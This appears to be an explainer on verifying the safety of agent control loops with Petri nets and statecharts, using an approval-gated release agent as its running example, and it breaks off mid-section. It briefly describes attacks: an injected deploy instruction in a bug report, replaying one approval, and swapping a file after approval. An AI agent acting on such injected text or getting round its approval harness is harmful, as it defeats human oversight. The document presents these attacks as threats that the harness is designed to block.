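# Petri nets and statecharts for verifying the safety of agent control loops

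## What does it mean to verify that an agent's control loop is safe?

An agent control loop is the cycle in which a system observes its surroundings, decides what to do, acts and receives the result. The agent may be a flight computer, a robot or a language model that calls software tools. Verifying that the loop is safe means proving, from a mathematical description of it, that no sequence of events leads to a state its designers have forbidden. Petri nets and statecharts are two diagram languages for writing that description. Each symbol in them has an exact meaning, so a computer can work out everything the diagram allows and check whether any of it leads to a forbidden state.

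### Two control loops

In US airspace, airliners with more than 30 seats must carry TCAS II, a computer that acts as a last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the computer interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft (radios that reply with data such as altitude), tracks each aircraft over several replies, and divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time until closest approach. For example, two jets six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds. When the time runs short, the computer displays a resolution advisory, a recommended manoeuvre up or down. The pilot flies the manoeuvre, and the next replies show whether the gap is growing. According to FAA slides, each cycle takes one second.

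A language-model agent runs a loop of the same shape, usually more slowly. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, use the example of an agent that releases software. It plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a human approval and deploys. The model only writes text. A program around it, the harness, carries out or refuses each tool call the model proposes. In the simplest arrangement, the model proposes a call, and the harness holds it until a person approves, then executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads in the next round. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) writes that text as a growing list, $[x, o_0, \ldots, o_k]$, where $x$ is the original request and each $o$ is the output of one tool call. It defines a run as unsafe if the agent ever requests a program from a given set of dangerous ones.

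Different things can go wrong in the two loops. A transponder may report the wrong altitude. A bug report that the release agent reads may contain a hidden instruction to deploy immediately, and the model may follow it. In both loops, the verifier checks whether any sequence of such events can reach a forbidden state.

### States, events and runs

A state records everything in the loop that matters at one moment, and an event is whatever changes one state into the next. *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (Chan, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) applies model checking to part of the TCAS II requirements. It describes a system by a set $Q$ of states, a set $I \subseteq Q$ of initial states, and a relation $R \subseteq Q \times Q$ that contains every permitted pair of current and next states. A run starts in an initial state and follows $R$ from each state to the next. A state is reachable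 if some run visits it.

The person who writes the model decides what belongs in the state. For a language-model agent, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists the state of the task, the agent's memory and the history of its tool calls. These determine facts such as whether the user has logged in or the budget has run out. The state excludes the billions of numbers inside the language model and usually the wording of its proposals. Often it excludes time as well. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) calls a model logical if it keeps the order of events but drops their times. Such a model is enough to check a rule like "no deployment before approval", but not to answer every question about an aircraft with 24 seconds left.

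The rest of this section uses a toy version of the release agent. It has three modes: Waiting (a proposal is awaiting human review), Approved, and Running (the tool call is under way). The state consists of the mode and one bit $h$, which equals 1 while a valid approval is on record. The loop starts in (Waiting, 0), and four events can occur.

| Event | Possible in | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| reject | Waiting | nothing changes; the agent proposes something else |
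| approve | Waiting | mode becomes Approved, $h$ becomes 1 |
| execute | Approved | mode becomes Running, $h$ keeps its value |
| return | Running | mode becomes Waiting, $h$ becomes 0 |

Three modes and two values of $h$ give six states, but only three are reachable: (Waiting, 0), (Approved, 1) and (Running, 1). The forbidden state is (Running, 0), in which a tool call is running without approval.

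### Safety and liveness

That no run ever enters (Running, 0) is a safety property: something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually does, for instance that every approved release is at some point live. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a property $P$ as a set of infinite runs (a run that stops counts as repeating its last state for ever). $P$ is a safety property if every run that violates it does so irreparably at some finite point. In symbols, with $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$, and $\beta$ for any infinite continuation:

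$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

$P$ is a liveness property if every finite sequence $\alpha$ can be extended by some $\beta$ so that $\alpha\beta \in P$.

When a run breaks a safety property, we can point to the place where it happened, as Lamport (2019) notes in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*. No log, however long, can show that a run has broken a liveness property, such as the requirement that an approved release eventually goes live, because the release might still go live after the log ends. Adding a deadline ("live within ten minutes", with a clock in the state) turns this requirement into a safety property, because a log can show that ten minutes passed without the release going live.

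Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent runs only tests until it deploys, and it does deploy" combines the safety property that the agent does nothing but run tests before it deploys with the liveness property that it eventually deploys. Both kinds matter for an agent, because a useless harness that refuses every tool call would still satisfy any ban on tool calls.

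The simplest safety property is an invariant, a condition that is true in every reachable state. Some safety properties, such as Alpern and Schneider's example of first come, first served, depend on the history of a run and can't be checked by looking at a single state. The usual remedy is to add the relevant history to the state. In the toy agent, the bit $h$ records that a human said yes.

### Why tests sample and proofs cover

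A test executes one run and inspects it. According to the FAA, the work on TCAS II included millions of computer simulations, and its safety studies estimated that there would be less than a tenth as many near mid-air collisions with the system as without it. The same studies found that TCAS II will itself cause a few. These estimates are useful, and a proof that some state is unreachable does not provide them. But they are based on encounters that someone chose to simulate, so they cannot establish that the system will never reach an unsafe state.

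Testing cannot cover every run of an agent's control loop because there are too many. The essay *Safety and Liveness* points out that even a program with three states has infinitely many behaviours, because it can visit those states in endlessly many orders. If each round of an agent's loop can turn out in ten ways, twenty rounds allow $10^{20}$ runs, and a million tests cover one in a hundred trillion of them. An attacker who plants instructions in a bug report is also deliberately looking for a run that the tests missed.

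A proof avoids this problem by reasoning about states instead of individual runs. The toy agent also has infinitely many runs, since a human may reject any number of proposals before approving one, but they all stay within the same three states. The proof therefore only has to show that the condition holds at the start and that no event can make it false. A condition that meets both requirements is called an inductive invariant.

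The requirement "if the mode is Running, then $h = 1$" is true in every run but is not inductive. It holds at the start, where the mode is Waiting. It also holds in the state (Approved, 0), because the mode there is not Running, but *execute* leads from that state to (Running, 0), where the requirement fails. No run ever reaches (Approved, 0), but the requirement alone does not rule that state out, so the induction step fails.

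The cure is to prove something stronger: "if the mode is Approved or Running, then $h = 1$".

- At the start the mode is Waiting, so there is nothing to check.
- *Reject* and *return* end in Waiting, so again there is nothing to check.
- *Approve* sets $h$ to 1.
- *Execute* begins in Approved, where the condition already guarantees $h = 1$, and leaves $h$ alone.

These few checks therefore show that the stronger condition holds after any number of events, and the original requirement follows from it. The checks don't depend on why the agent proposed an action, so the method can be applied to language models. Gu and Zhu prove their central safety theorem by this kind of induction. They show that the net inside their harness matches the running system at the start and that every later change preserves the match, whatever the model proposes, as long as four assumptions about the surrounding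 system hold.

Finding the stronger condition is the hard part, and it can take ingenuity in a large model. Petri nets help because simple linear algebra yields many such conditions mechanically. Proving liveness takes a different argument, usually that some quantity falls with each event and cannot fall forever.

### Model checking and counterexamples

Model checking uses exhaustive search instead of ingenuity. In its simplest form, the checker starts from the initial states, adds every state that one event can produce, and repeats until it finds no new ones, testing the property as it goes. Engineers state the property in a temporal logic, a notation for claims about a system's runs. In the one that Chan and colleagues used, A means "on every path from here" and G means "in every state along the path", so "AG safe" means that every reachable state is safe. E means "on some path" and F means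 "in some state along the path", so "AG EF restart" means that a restart remains possible from every reachable state. If "AG safe" is false, the checker normally returns a counterexample, a finite path from an initial state to an unsafe one. The main obstacle is that the number of states often grows exponentially with the length of the system's description.

Suppose the human in the toy example can also change her mind through a new event, *withdraw*, which sets $h$ to 0. In Approved, this event returns the loop to Waiting, but in Running the mode stays the same because the call has already gone out. A model checker would now report the sequence approve, execute, withdraw, which ends in (Running, 0).

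The counterexample could reflect a problem in the specification, the model or the property, and Chan and colleagues describe checking as a cycle in which the engineer may go on to change any of the three. Perhaps withdrawing approval should abort the call, and the design needs changing. Perhaps the real tool already aborts in that case, and the model is wrong. Or perhaps the designers only meant that no call may *start* without approval, in which case the loop was fine and the property was too strong. In practice, much of the value of checking comes from discovering problems like these.

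If the requirement stands and nobody can abort the call, it matters which events the harness can refuse. Ramadge and Wonham divide events into controllable ones, which a controller can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, such as the breakdown of a machine or the loss of a message. They use the term "supervisor" for a controller that works only by disabling controllable events. In one of their examples, a machine is idle, working or down. Starting the machine is controllable and breaking down is not, so a supervisor that must never let the machine go down has to prevent it from ever starting.

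The release agent is in the same position. Its harness can refuse *execute* but not *withdraw*, which is a human decision. Gu and Zhu class human decisions, tool results and incidents as uncontrollable. The last chance to avoid (Running, 0) comes before the call goes out, so a safe supervisor would have to refuse every call. In the aircraft loop, the pilots' actions are uncontrollable. The FAA notes that pilots manoeuvred opposite to the advisory on their display in a near miss over Japan in 2001 and in the 2002 collision at Überlingen, Germany. A proof that assumes pilots follow advisories does not cover those encounters.

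### Why two diagram languages

One could write any finite loop as a flat list of states and arrows, as above, but the list quickly becomes too long. Ten independent components with three states each have 59,049 combinations. Petri nets and statecharts both avoid drawing them all. A Petri net represents a state as quantities of things held in different places, which suits whatever an agent can use up (approvals, units of budget, the lock on a file) and lets unrelated actions proceed side by side. A statechart puts states inside other states, so that one arrow from an outer state interrupts whatever is happening inside it. In a statechart of a flight, for example, a single arrow can represent the pilot ejecting from any airborne state.

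Petri nets go back to Carl Adam Petri's doctoral thesis, *Kommunikation mit Automaten* (1962). According to Brauer and Reisig's *Carl Adam Petri and "Petri Nets"*, the thesis began with the problem of adding parts to a computer in mid-calculation and arrived at components that share no clock. Statecharts date from Harel's *Statecharts* (1987), which grew out of consulting work on an avionics system for Israel Aircraft Industries. Harel admired how Petri nets treat concurrency but thought they lacked a satisfactory hierarchy, with no natural way to say that one event applies across many lower-level states at once. Both formalisms are useful for modelling a release agent that has three unspent approvals, two tests running in parallel and an incident that may freeze everything at any moment.

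## How does a Petri net represent the loop, and how does it prove an invariant?

In a Petri net, each event changes the quantities that make up the state by fixed amounts. For instance, starting a tool call always uses up one approval and one unit of budget. We can therefore use linear algebra to prove that some conditions hold in every reachable state, without listing those states.

### Places, transitions and tokens

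A Petri net has two kinds of node, places and transitions. Places, drawn as circles, hold tokens. A token may stand for a resource, a permission or the fact that a condition is true. Transitions, drawn as bars or boxes, are the events. Arcs connect places to transitions and transitions to places, and the weight of an arc is the number of tokens it moves. Murata's 1989 survey, *Petri Nets*, starts with the reaction that makes water. One transition takes two tokens from a place for hydrogen and one from a place for oxygen, and puts two into a place for water.

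The number of tokens in every place is the marking, $M$, and this is the state of the net. Write $\mathrm{Pre}(p,t)$ for the weight of the arc from place $p$ to transition $t$, and $\mathrm{Post}(p,t)$ for the weight of the arc from $t$ to $p$, with 0 where there is no arc. A transition $t$ is enabled if $M(p) \ge \mathrm{Pre}(p,t)$ for every place $p$, so that all the tokens it needs are there. An enabled transition can fire, which produces the marking

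$$M'(p) = M(p) - \mathrm{Pre}(p,t) + \mathrm{Post}(p,t).$$

According to Murata, this firing rule is the only rule a newcomer has to learn. An enabled transition does not have to fire, and may never do so. A net therefore describes what can happen without specifying what will, which suits an agent whose next proposal nobody can predict.

A release agent with a budget of three tool calls needs six places. *Idle*, *proposed*, *approved* and *running* record how far the current proposal has got. *Budget* holds the calls still available, and *spent* holds the calls already made. At the start there is one token in idle and three are in budget. Five transitions move them:

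- *propose* takes a token from idle and puts one into proposed;
- *reject* takes a token from proposed and puts one into idle;
- *approve* takes a token from proposed and puts one into approved;
- *execute* takes one token from approved and one from budget, and puts one into running and one into spent;
- *finish* takes a token from running and puts one into idle.

Approve and reject need the same token, so only one of them can fire for each proposal. The choice belongs to the human reviewer.

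Execute uses up the approval, so the approval can't be withdrawn once a call has started. The net therefore models the weaker of the requirements considered for the toy agent, that no call may *start* without approval.

### The incidence matrix and the state equation

Subtracting what a transition takes from what it gives yields the incidence matrix, $C(p,t) = \mathrm{Post}(p,t) - \mathrm{Pre}(p,t)$. It has a row for each place and a column for each transition (Murata arranges it the other way round). For the release agent it looks like this:

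| $C$ | propose | reject | approve | execute | finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| proposed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| approved | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| running | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| spent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Firing a transition adds its column to the marking. After a whole run, the marking depends only on how often each transition has fired. If the vector $y$ lists those counts and $M_0$ is the initial marking, then

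$$M = M_0 + Cy.$$

This is the state equation. For example, the run propose, reject, propose, approve, execute has counts $y = (2,1,1,1,0)$ and starts from the initial marking $M_0 = (1,0,0,0,3,0)$. The first row gives $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$ tokens in idle, and the second gives $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$ in proposed. The remaining rows give zero tokens in approved, one in running, two in budget and one in spent. This matches the run, since one call is under way and two more are available.

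The calculation doesn't use the order of the five events. This makes the equation easy to work with, but it also means the equation sometimes has solutions that no run can produce.

### Sums that no transition can change

Give each place a weight, and write the weights as a row vector $x$. Multiplying the state equation by $x$ gives $xM = xM_0 + xCy$. If $xC = 0$, the last term vanishes whatever $y$ is, and

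$$xM = xM_0$$

holds at every reachable marking. Such an $x$ is a place invariant. The condition $xC = 0$ means that every transition puts back exactly as much weight as it takes. Checking it requires one sum per transition, however many runs the net has and however long they are. Moody, Yamalidou and colleagues (1994), in *Feedback Control of Petri Nets Based on Place Invariants*, compute these vectors by solving $xC = 0$ in whole numbers, without running the net at all. The converse holds too, as Murata notes: if a weighted sum stays constant from every possible initial marking, its weights satisfy $xC = 0$.

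For the release agent, each transition contributes one equation:

- propose and reject both require $x_{\text{idle}} = x_{\text{proposed}}$;
- approve requires $x_{\text{proposed}} = x_{\text{approved}}$;
- finish requires $x_{\text{running}} = x_{\text{idle}}$;
- execute requires $x_{\text{approved}} + x_{\text{budget}} = x_{\text{running}} + x_{\text{spent}}$.

Idle, proposed, approved and running must therefore all have the same weight. Once they do, the equation for execute forces budget and spent to have equal weights as well. So every place invariant of this net is a combination of $(1,1,1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,0,1,1)$. Putting in the initial marking gives

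$$\text{idle} + \text{proposed} + \text{approved} + \text{running} = 1,$$
$$\text{budget} + \text{spent} = 3.$$

No place can hold fewer than zero tokens, so the first equation limits the place running to one token, and the second limits the place spent to three. The first limit means the agent never has two calls under way at once. Only execute adds tokens to spent and nothing removes them, so the number of tokens in spent equals the number of calls the agent has made. The agent therefore makes at most three calls in any run, however many proposals it submits.

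The same reasoning works for any net. *Home Spaces and Semiflows for the Analysis of Parameterized Petri Nets* (Memmi, 2025) states that if no weight in $x$ is negative, a place $p$ with $x(p) > 0$ can never hold more than $xM_0 / x(p)$ tokens. If several such invariants cover the same place, the smallest bound applies. Invariants can also have negative weights, but these don't give such a bound by themselves, because growth in a place with positive weight can be offset by growth in a place with negative weight.

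Every place invariant is also an inductive invariant, and here a few equations were enough to find it.

The proof also does not grow with the numbers in the model. Suppose ten agents share a budget of 100 calls, so that idle starts with ten tokens and budget with 100. The net now has 28,171 reachable markings, but the matrix and the two vectors stay the same. Only the right-hand sides change, to 10 and 100.

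Each transition the designers add gives them one new column to check. Suppose a programmer decides that calls that time out should not count against the budget, and adds a transition *timeout* that takes the token from running and puts one token into idle and another into budget. With the first vector the new column sums to $1 - 1 = 0$, so there is still at most one call at a time. With the second it sums to 1, so budget and spent no longer add up to a constant, and an agent whose calls keep timing out can make an unlimited number of them.

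Unequal weights are useful when one action needs several units of something at once. Murata models $k$ programs that read and write a shared memory. There are $k$ permits. A reader takes one and a writer takes all of them, which leads to the invariant

$$\text{reading} + \text{permits} + k \cdot \text{writing} = k.$$

If one program is writing, the last term equals $k$, so no program is reading. Two programs cannot write at once, because the term would then be $2k$. This argument proves the rule for every value of $k$, whereas a search of the states would have to be repeated for each one.

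Memmi points out that solving the equations can also reveal unexpected invariants, which may expose a gap in the specification or an unsuspected function of the system. In the release agent, budget + spent = 3 means that an empty budget stays empty. If the designer expected the budget to be refilled every morning, the net is missing a transition.

### Fifteen markings, one of them dead

The release agent is small enough to search completely. Under the invariants, one of four places holds a single token, and budget and spent share three tokens, so there are $4 \times 4 = 16$ candidate markings. The table gives the fewest firings needed to reach each one from the start.

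| Budget, spent | idle | proposed | approved | running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | unreachable |
| 2, 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0, 3 | 12 | 13 | 14 (dead) | 11 |

Fifteen markings are reachable, and some transition is enabled at all but one of them. The exception has a token in approved and none in budget. Nothing can fire there because execute needs a unit of budget and no other transition takes tokens from approved. The loop reaches this marking if the agent makes three calls and proposes a fourth, and the human approves it.

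This marking satisfies both invariants, since the agent has not made a fourth call and does not have two calls running. The loop is safe, but it is permanently stuck with an approval it cannot use. Preventing this requires changing the net or adding a supervisor that blocks some earlier event.

The invariants can help to find dead markings. At a dead marking, idle, proposed and running must all be empty, because a token in any of them would enable a transition. By the first invariant, the token must then be in approved. With a token there, execute is disabled only if budget is empty, so spent must hold three tokens. This leaves one candidate marking, and the remaining step is to find a run that reaches it.

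The place invariant has a counterpart for transitions, which Murata calls a T-invariant. It is a vector of counts $y$ with $Cy = 0$. If a run fires each transition the number of times given in $y$, it ends at the marking where it began. In the release agent, the only solutions are multiples of $(1,1,0,0,0)$, which represents one proposal followed by one rejection. The loop can therefore run forever only if the human keeps rejecting proposals.

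### Why a solution of the state equation may not be a run

Both invariants allow the sixteenth candidate, in which a call is running and spent is empty, but the state equation rules it out. By the last row of $C$, spent is empty only if execute has never fired. The row for running then requires $0 - y_{\text{finish}} = 1$, so finish would have to fire $-1$ times. The state equation is therefore stricter than the invariants if the counts must be non-negative whole numbers. For this net, it has solutions for exactly the fifteen reachable markings.

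It is not exact for every net. Consider an agent that must lock a file before editing it. The transition *begin* takes one token from *waiting* and one from *lock*, and puts one into *editing*. The transition *end* takes the token from *editing*, puts one into *edited* and returns one to *lock*. Suppose another program has crashed while holding the lock, and the only token is in *waiting*. *Begin* cannot fire because *lock* is empty, and *end* cannot fire because *editing* is empty, so the agent will never edit the file.

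The state equation nevertheless has a solution for the marking in which edited holds one token and everything else is empty. Let begin and end fire once each:

$$\text{waiting} = 1 - 1 = 0, \quad \text{lock} = 0 - 1 + 1 = 0, \quad \text{editing} = 0 + 1 - 1 = 0, \quad \text{edited} = 0 + 1 = 1.$$

The totals are right, but `begin` would need a lock token that only `end` can supply. The equation constrains only the token totals at the end of the run, so it can hold even when a transition lacks the tokens it needs to fire.

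So a solution is necessary for a marking to be reachable, but not sufficient. The equation is still useful for proving safety, because if it has no solution for a forbidden marking, the loop cannot reach that marking. If it has a solution, the engineer has to look further. Murata gives a net in which the smallest solution corresponds to no run but a larger one does, because the run needs extra firings to supply a missing token. Murata also proves that in a net without directed cycles, any solution in non-negative whole numbers corresponds to a run, but this is little help with a control loop, which has a cycle by definition.

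For the locked file, lock and editing both start empty. Each transition that puts a token into either place also takes one from lock or editing, so both places stay empty. Murata calls a set of places with this property a siphon. Memmi has another rule that leads to the same result. If $x$ is a place invariant without negative weights, and $xM_0$ is less than the weight $t$ needs in order to fire, $x\,\mathrm{Pre}(\cdot,t)$, then $t$ can never fire. Lock + editing is such an invariant. It equals 0 and begin needs 1, so begin can never fire.

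### Spending an approval or testing it

Some actions need a condition to be true but do not use it up. For example, an agent that has logged in is still logged in after its next call. Gu and Zhu have the modeller decide whether a transition consumes each of its preconditions or only tests it. Consuming a condition removes the token from its place, while testing it removes the token and immediately returns it, so the arcs between the transition and that place form a self-loop.

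The `execute` transition should consume the approval for a release, so that each approval works only once. If `approve` instead sets a flag, by putting a token into a place that `execute` only tests, the token remains after the first execution. An attacker who gets the agent to repeat the call can then replay the same approval repeatedly, and the harness will not detect the reuse.

The two designs lead to different equations. If execute spends the approval, the row of the state equation for approved is

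$$M(\text{approved}) = M_0(\text{approved}) + y_{\text{approve}} - y_{\text{execute}}.$$

The left-hand side cannot be negative, so if there are no approvals at the start, $y_{\text{execute}} \le y_{\text{approve}}$. This means the agent never makes more calls than the human has approved. If execute only tests the flag, it returns the token it takes, so its entry in the matrix is 0. Then $y_{\text{execute}}$ disappears from the row, and the row no longer limits the number of calls to the number of approvals.

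That zero also makes a transition that tests a flag look the same in the matrix as one that does not need the flag, so the state equation may have solutions in which the agent acts without the flag. Murata therefore uses matrix equations only for nets without self-loops. A modeller can remove a self-loop by splitting the transition into two with a new place between them, so that the first takes the token and the second returns it.

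Testing that a place is *empty* is harder, because the firing rule only requires that input places hold enough tokens. Some nets have an inhibitor arc that tests for zero tokens, but according to Murata it gives them the power of Turing machines, which limits what an algorithm can decide about them. If a place has a known capacity, it is simpler to add a second place that represents the unused capacity. In the release agent, spent already does this for budget. Three tokens in spent mean that the budget is gone, so a transition that then hands the task to a human can test for those three tokens.

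### Counting without a limit

In the six-place loop, the human reviews one proposal at a time, so the approved place never holds more than one token. If she could instead approve any number of routine releases in advance for the agent to use later, the rule that executions never exceed approvals would still need only one place. The approve transition adds a token to that place, and the execute transition removes one. Gu and Zhu treat it as a monitor place, which is a place that enforces a linear constraint.

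Gu and Zhu show that no finite automaton can enforce this rule exactly. An automaton with 100 states, for example, could receive any number of approvals from 0 to 100 before the first execution. These are 101 cases, so at least two must leave it in the same state, say 40 approvals and 70. It has to permit 70 executions in a row after 70 approvals, so it will also permit 70 after 40 approvals, which is 30 more than the human approved. The same argument applies to any finite number of states.

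An automaton does work if the maximum number of unspent approvals is fixed in advance. For a maximum of $K$, it needs $K + 1$ states, one for each number from 0 to $K$. Nets can express everything automata can, and more. For example, one of Murata's nets generates every string made of some number of $a$'s, then the same number of $b$'s, then the same number of $c$'s.

A real harness runs on a computer with finite memory, so one could always set some limit. The net's practical advantage is that its proof is equally short for a limit of three, three million or none. Without a limit, however, there are infinitely many reachable markings, and a search that lists them one by one never ends. Gu and Zhu therefore assume a bounded net when they compute a supervisor. The inequality between executions and approvals does not need this assumption, because it comes from a single row of the state equation.

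### Tokens that carry data

Ordinary tokens are indistinguishable, so two tokens in the place `approved` do not record which two proposals the human read. Even a single agent can exploit this by getting approval for a harmless build, swapping the file and then executing. This satisfies the counting rule, because there is one approval and one execution, but the agent has deployed software that the human did not approve.

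Coloured Petri nets, introduced by Kurt Jensen, attach data to tokens. A token's data, called its colour, can be any value, such as a number, a name or the hash of a file (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's contents change). Each place accepts only tokens whose colours belong to a given set. The labels on the arcs contain variables, and a transition fires for one choice of their values, called a binding. A transition can also have a guard, a condition that excludes some bindings.

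In the harness that Gu and Zhu propose, approve marks its token with the hash of the approved file. When the agent asks to execute a file, the harness computes that file's hash itself, and execute can fire only if there is an approval with the same hash. If the file was swapped after approval, its hash is different and execute can't fire. The counting rule then holds for each hash separately. If the human approved a malicious file, the harness will still execute it.

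If the sets of colours are finite, a coloured net is shorthand for an ordinary one. Unfolding it replaces each place with one copy for every colour it accepts, and each transition with one copy for every binding its guard allows. If the tokens in the release agent's proposed, approved and running places carry the hash of one of $n$ files, unfolding gives $3n + 3$ places and $5n$ transitions. With two files there are 9 places and 10 transitions, and the number of reachable markings rises from 15 to 26. There are now two dead markings, because the useless approval can be for either file. All the algebra still applies, and the first invariant now includes every copy of the three coloured places.

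Unfolding soon produces very large nets. A common type of hash has $2^{256}$ possible values, so the modeller must restrict the set to the hashes of the few files in use. Unfolding can copy a transition for every combination of its variables' values, so three variables with 100 values each can produce a million transitions. Gu and Zhu note that the unfolded net can be exponentially larger than the coloured one, and that its set of reachable markings can be exponentially larger again.

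*A Practical Approach To Verifying Structural Invariants In Colored Petri Nets* (Capra, 2026) instead checks invariants directly on the coloured net. The weights are then functions rather than numbers. Such a function might keep one part of a token's data and drop the rest. The test is still $xC = 0$, but with function composition in place of multiplication. In one example, a factory has $N$ production lines with $K$ components each, and a single coloured invariant expresses that the factory neither loses nor duplicates workpieces. Capra counts $N^2K$ corresponding invariants in the unfolded net, which is eight for two lines with two components each. The coloured invariant doesn't contain $N$ or $K$, so one check covers factories of different sizes.

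This approach is better at confirming invariants than at finding them. The modeller has to suggest a candidate, and software then simplifies the composed functions to check whether they cancel. Capra describes this as semi-automatic and says existing methods can generate all the invariants only for restricted classes of coloured nets.

If each arc always moves the same number of tokens, we can narrow the search for coloured invariants. Ignoring the colours and keeping only those numbers leaves an ordinary net, which Capra calls the skeleton, and every coloured invariant must correspond to a place invariant of the skeleton. For the release agent with file hashes, the skeleton is the six-place loop itself, so the search can start from the two vectors found above. In Capra's model of a network whose nodes broadcast messages and acknowledge them, the skeleton has no place invariant with non-negative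 weights, so the coloured net has none either, and a proof about that protocol needs another method.

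## How does a statechart represent the loop, and how is it checked?

An incident may require the release agent to stop, whatever it is doing. The six-place Petri net needs a separate transition for this out of each of idle, proposed, approved and running, plus another for every stage the designers add later, while a statechart needs only one arrow for all of them. But several arrows in a statechart can apply at the same moment, and which one the system follows depends on a rule outside the diagram. Statechart tools use different rules, so the same diagram can be safe in one tool and unsafe in another.

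### Nested states and the stop arrow

In December 1982 Harel began consulting for Israel Aircraft Industries, where he worked with the avionics engineers on its Lavi fighter aircraft. Harel recalls in *Statecharts in the Making* that their specification filled two volumes of 900 to 1,000 pages each. When he asked what happened if the pilot pressed a certain button, they found a clause in one volume and an exception in the other. By the eighth or ninth question, often nobody knew the answer. He started writing the behaviour down as structured text with sketches in the margin, and noticed that the engineers understood the sketches better.

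In a statechart, a rounded box is a state and an arrow is a transition. The arrow's label has up to three parts, written here as *event [guard] / action*. If the guard (a condition) is true when the event occurs, the system follows the arrow and carries out the action. A box can contain other boxes. If the outer box is an or-state, the system is in exactly one of the inner states whenever it is in the outer one.

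Suppose an or-state called Active contains Idle, Proposed, Approved and Running, and a state called Stopped lies beside it. An arrow labelled *stop* from the edge of Active to Stopped applies in all four inner states, and in any state a designer later adds inside Active. Harel considers this the main way statecharts reduce the number of arrows.

An arrow from Stopped back to Active doesn't specify which inner state the system enters. By default, it enters Idle, which is marked by a small arrow with no source. The designer can instead end the arrow from Stopped at an H, for history, and the system then enters the inner state it visited most recently. A plain H applies to only one level of nesting. If Running had inner states of its own, H would return the system to Running but start it in the default state there, while H* would restore the exact state at every level.

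History is risky for an agent because, if *stop* interrupts a tool call, returning by history leads straight back to Running without a new approval and can repeat the call. In the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of software diagrams that includes a form of statechart, a state can have an entry behaviour, which runs whenever the system enters that state. André, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formalizing UML State Machines for Automated Verification* that this behaviour runs again when the system enters by history. If the entry behaviour of Running sends the tool call, the agent sends it twice on one approval. Default entry to Idle avoids this, as does Harel's *clear-history* action, which makes the next entry go to the default. Harel's main example, a digital watch, clears its history this way when the battery dies.

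### Parallel regions

An outer state can also be an and-state. Dashed lines divide it into regions, and the system is in one state in every region at once. In Harel's watch example, the "alive" state has six regions, including one for the light and one for the battery.

A configuration is the set of states that are active together. Chan and colleagues define it by three conditions: it contains the outermost state, all the states directly inside each and-state it contains, and exactly one of the states directly inside each or-state it contains. The number of configurations for an or-state is therefore the sum of the numbers for its inner states, and the number for an and-state is the product of the numbers for its regions.

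The rest of this section uses a release agent with two regions. Work has the states Idle, Proposed, Approved and Running, and Status has the states Open and Frozen. This gives $4 \times 2 = 8$ configurations. The agent starts in Idle and Open.

| Region | From | Label | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Idle | propose | Proposed |
| Work | Proposed | reject | Idle |
| Work | Proposed | approve | Approved |
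| Work | Approved | execute [in Open] | Running |
| Work | Running | finish | Idle |
| Work | Running | freeze | Idle |
| Status | Open | freeze | Frozen |
| Status | Frozen | thaw | Open |

The agent must never be in Running and Frozen at the same time. To ensure this, the *execute* arrow has a guard that requires Open, and the *freeze* arrow aborts a running call in the same reaction that freezes the system.

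The table shows two ways in which regions influence each other. They can respond to the same event, as both do to *freeze*, and a guard in one region can refer to the current state of another. The remaining way is broadcast, in which an action generates an event that every region can react to. The sender does not wait for a receiver, and an event that no arrow responds to has no effect.

### Microsteps and steps

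One event can trigger others, so a statechart has no exact meaning until someone defines how these chains of events proceed. Chan and colleagues define this for RSML, the statechart dialect used for the TCAS II requirements. The state of their model is a triple $(C, E, V)$, where $C$ is the configuration, $E$ is the set of events present, and $V$ gives the values of the inputs. A transition is enabled if its source is in $C$, its event is in $E$ and its guard is true.

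A transition's scope is the smallest or-state that contains both its source and its target. Two enabled transitions conflict, meaning they cannot be taken together, if they have the same scope or if one scope lies inside the other. *Approve* and *reject* both have the scope Work, so they conflict. The *freeze* transition from Open to Frozen has the scope Status, so it does not conflict with any transition in Work.

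In a microstep, the system takes a set $T$ of enabled transitions that do not conflict. The set must be maximal, which means that every enabled transition outside it conflicts with one inside it. The next state is then

$$C' = \Big(C \setminus \bigcup_{t \in T} \mathrm{Exits}(t)\Big) \cup \bigcup_{t \in T} \mathrm{Enters}(t), \qquad E' = \bigcup_{t \in T} \mathrm{acts}(t), \qquad V' = V.$$

In each microstep, the system leaves the old states and enters the new ones, and the events that the actions generate replace the old events. Microsteps repeat until no transition is enabled and the chart is stable. The whole sequence, starting from the outside events, is one step. New outside events can occur and inputs can change only between steps. This assumption, called the synchrony hypothesis, treats the chart as infinitely faster than its surroundings.

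For example, suppose *freeze* comes from a third region, Monitor, in which an arrow labelled *alert / freeze* leads from Watching to Alarmed. A call is running when an alert arrives. In the first microstep, Monitor moves to Alarmed and generates *freeze*. In the second, Work moves from Running to Idle while Status moves from Open to Frozen. No event is left, so the step ends.

If one arrow generates *a* in response to *b* and another generates *b* in response to *a*, the chain may never end, so the chart never becomes stable again. Harel left such cycles to the formal semantics, which he expected to treat them as undefined. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, they are infinite runs. A model checker can rule them out by verifying "AG AF stable", which means that on every path the chart keeps becoming stable again.

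### Two events at once

The two-region agent is in Approved and Open when *execute* and *freeze* arrive almost together. Whether this is dangerous depends on the tool.

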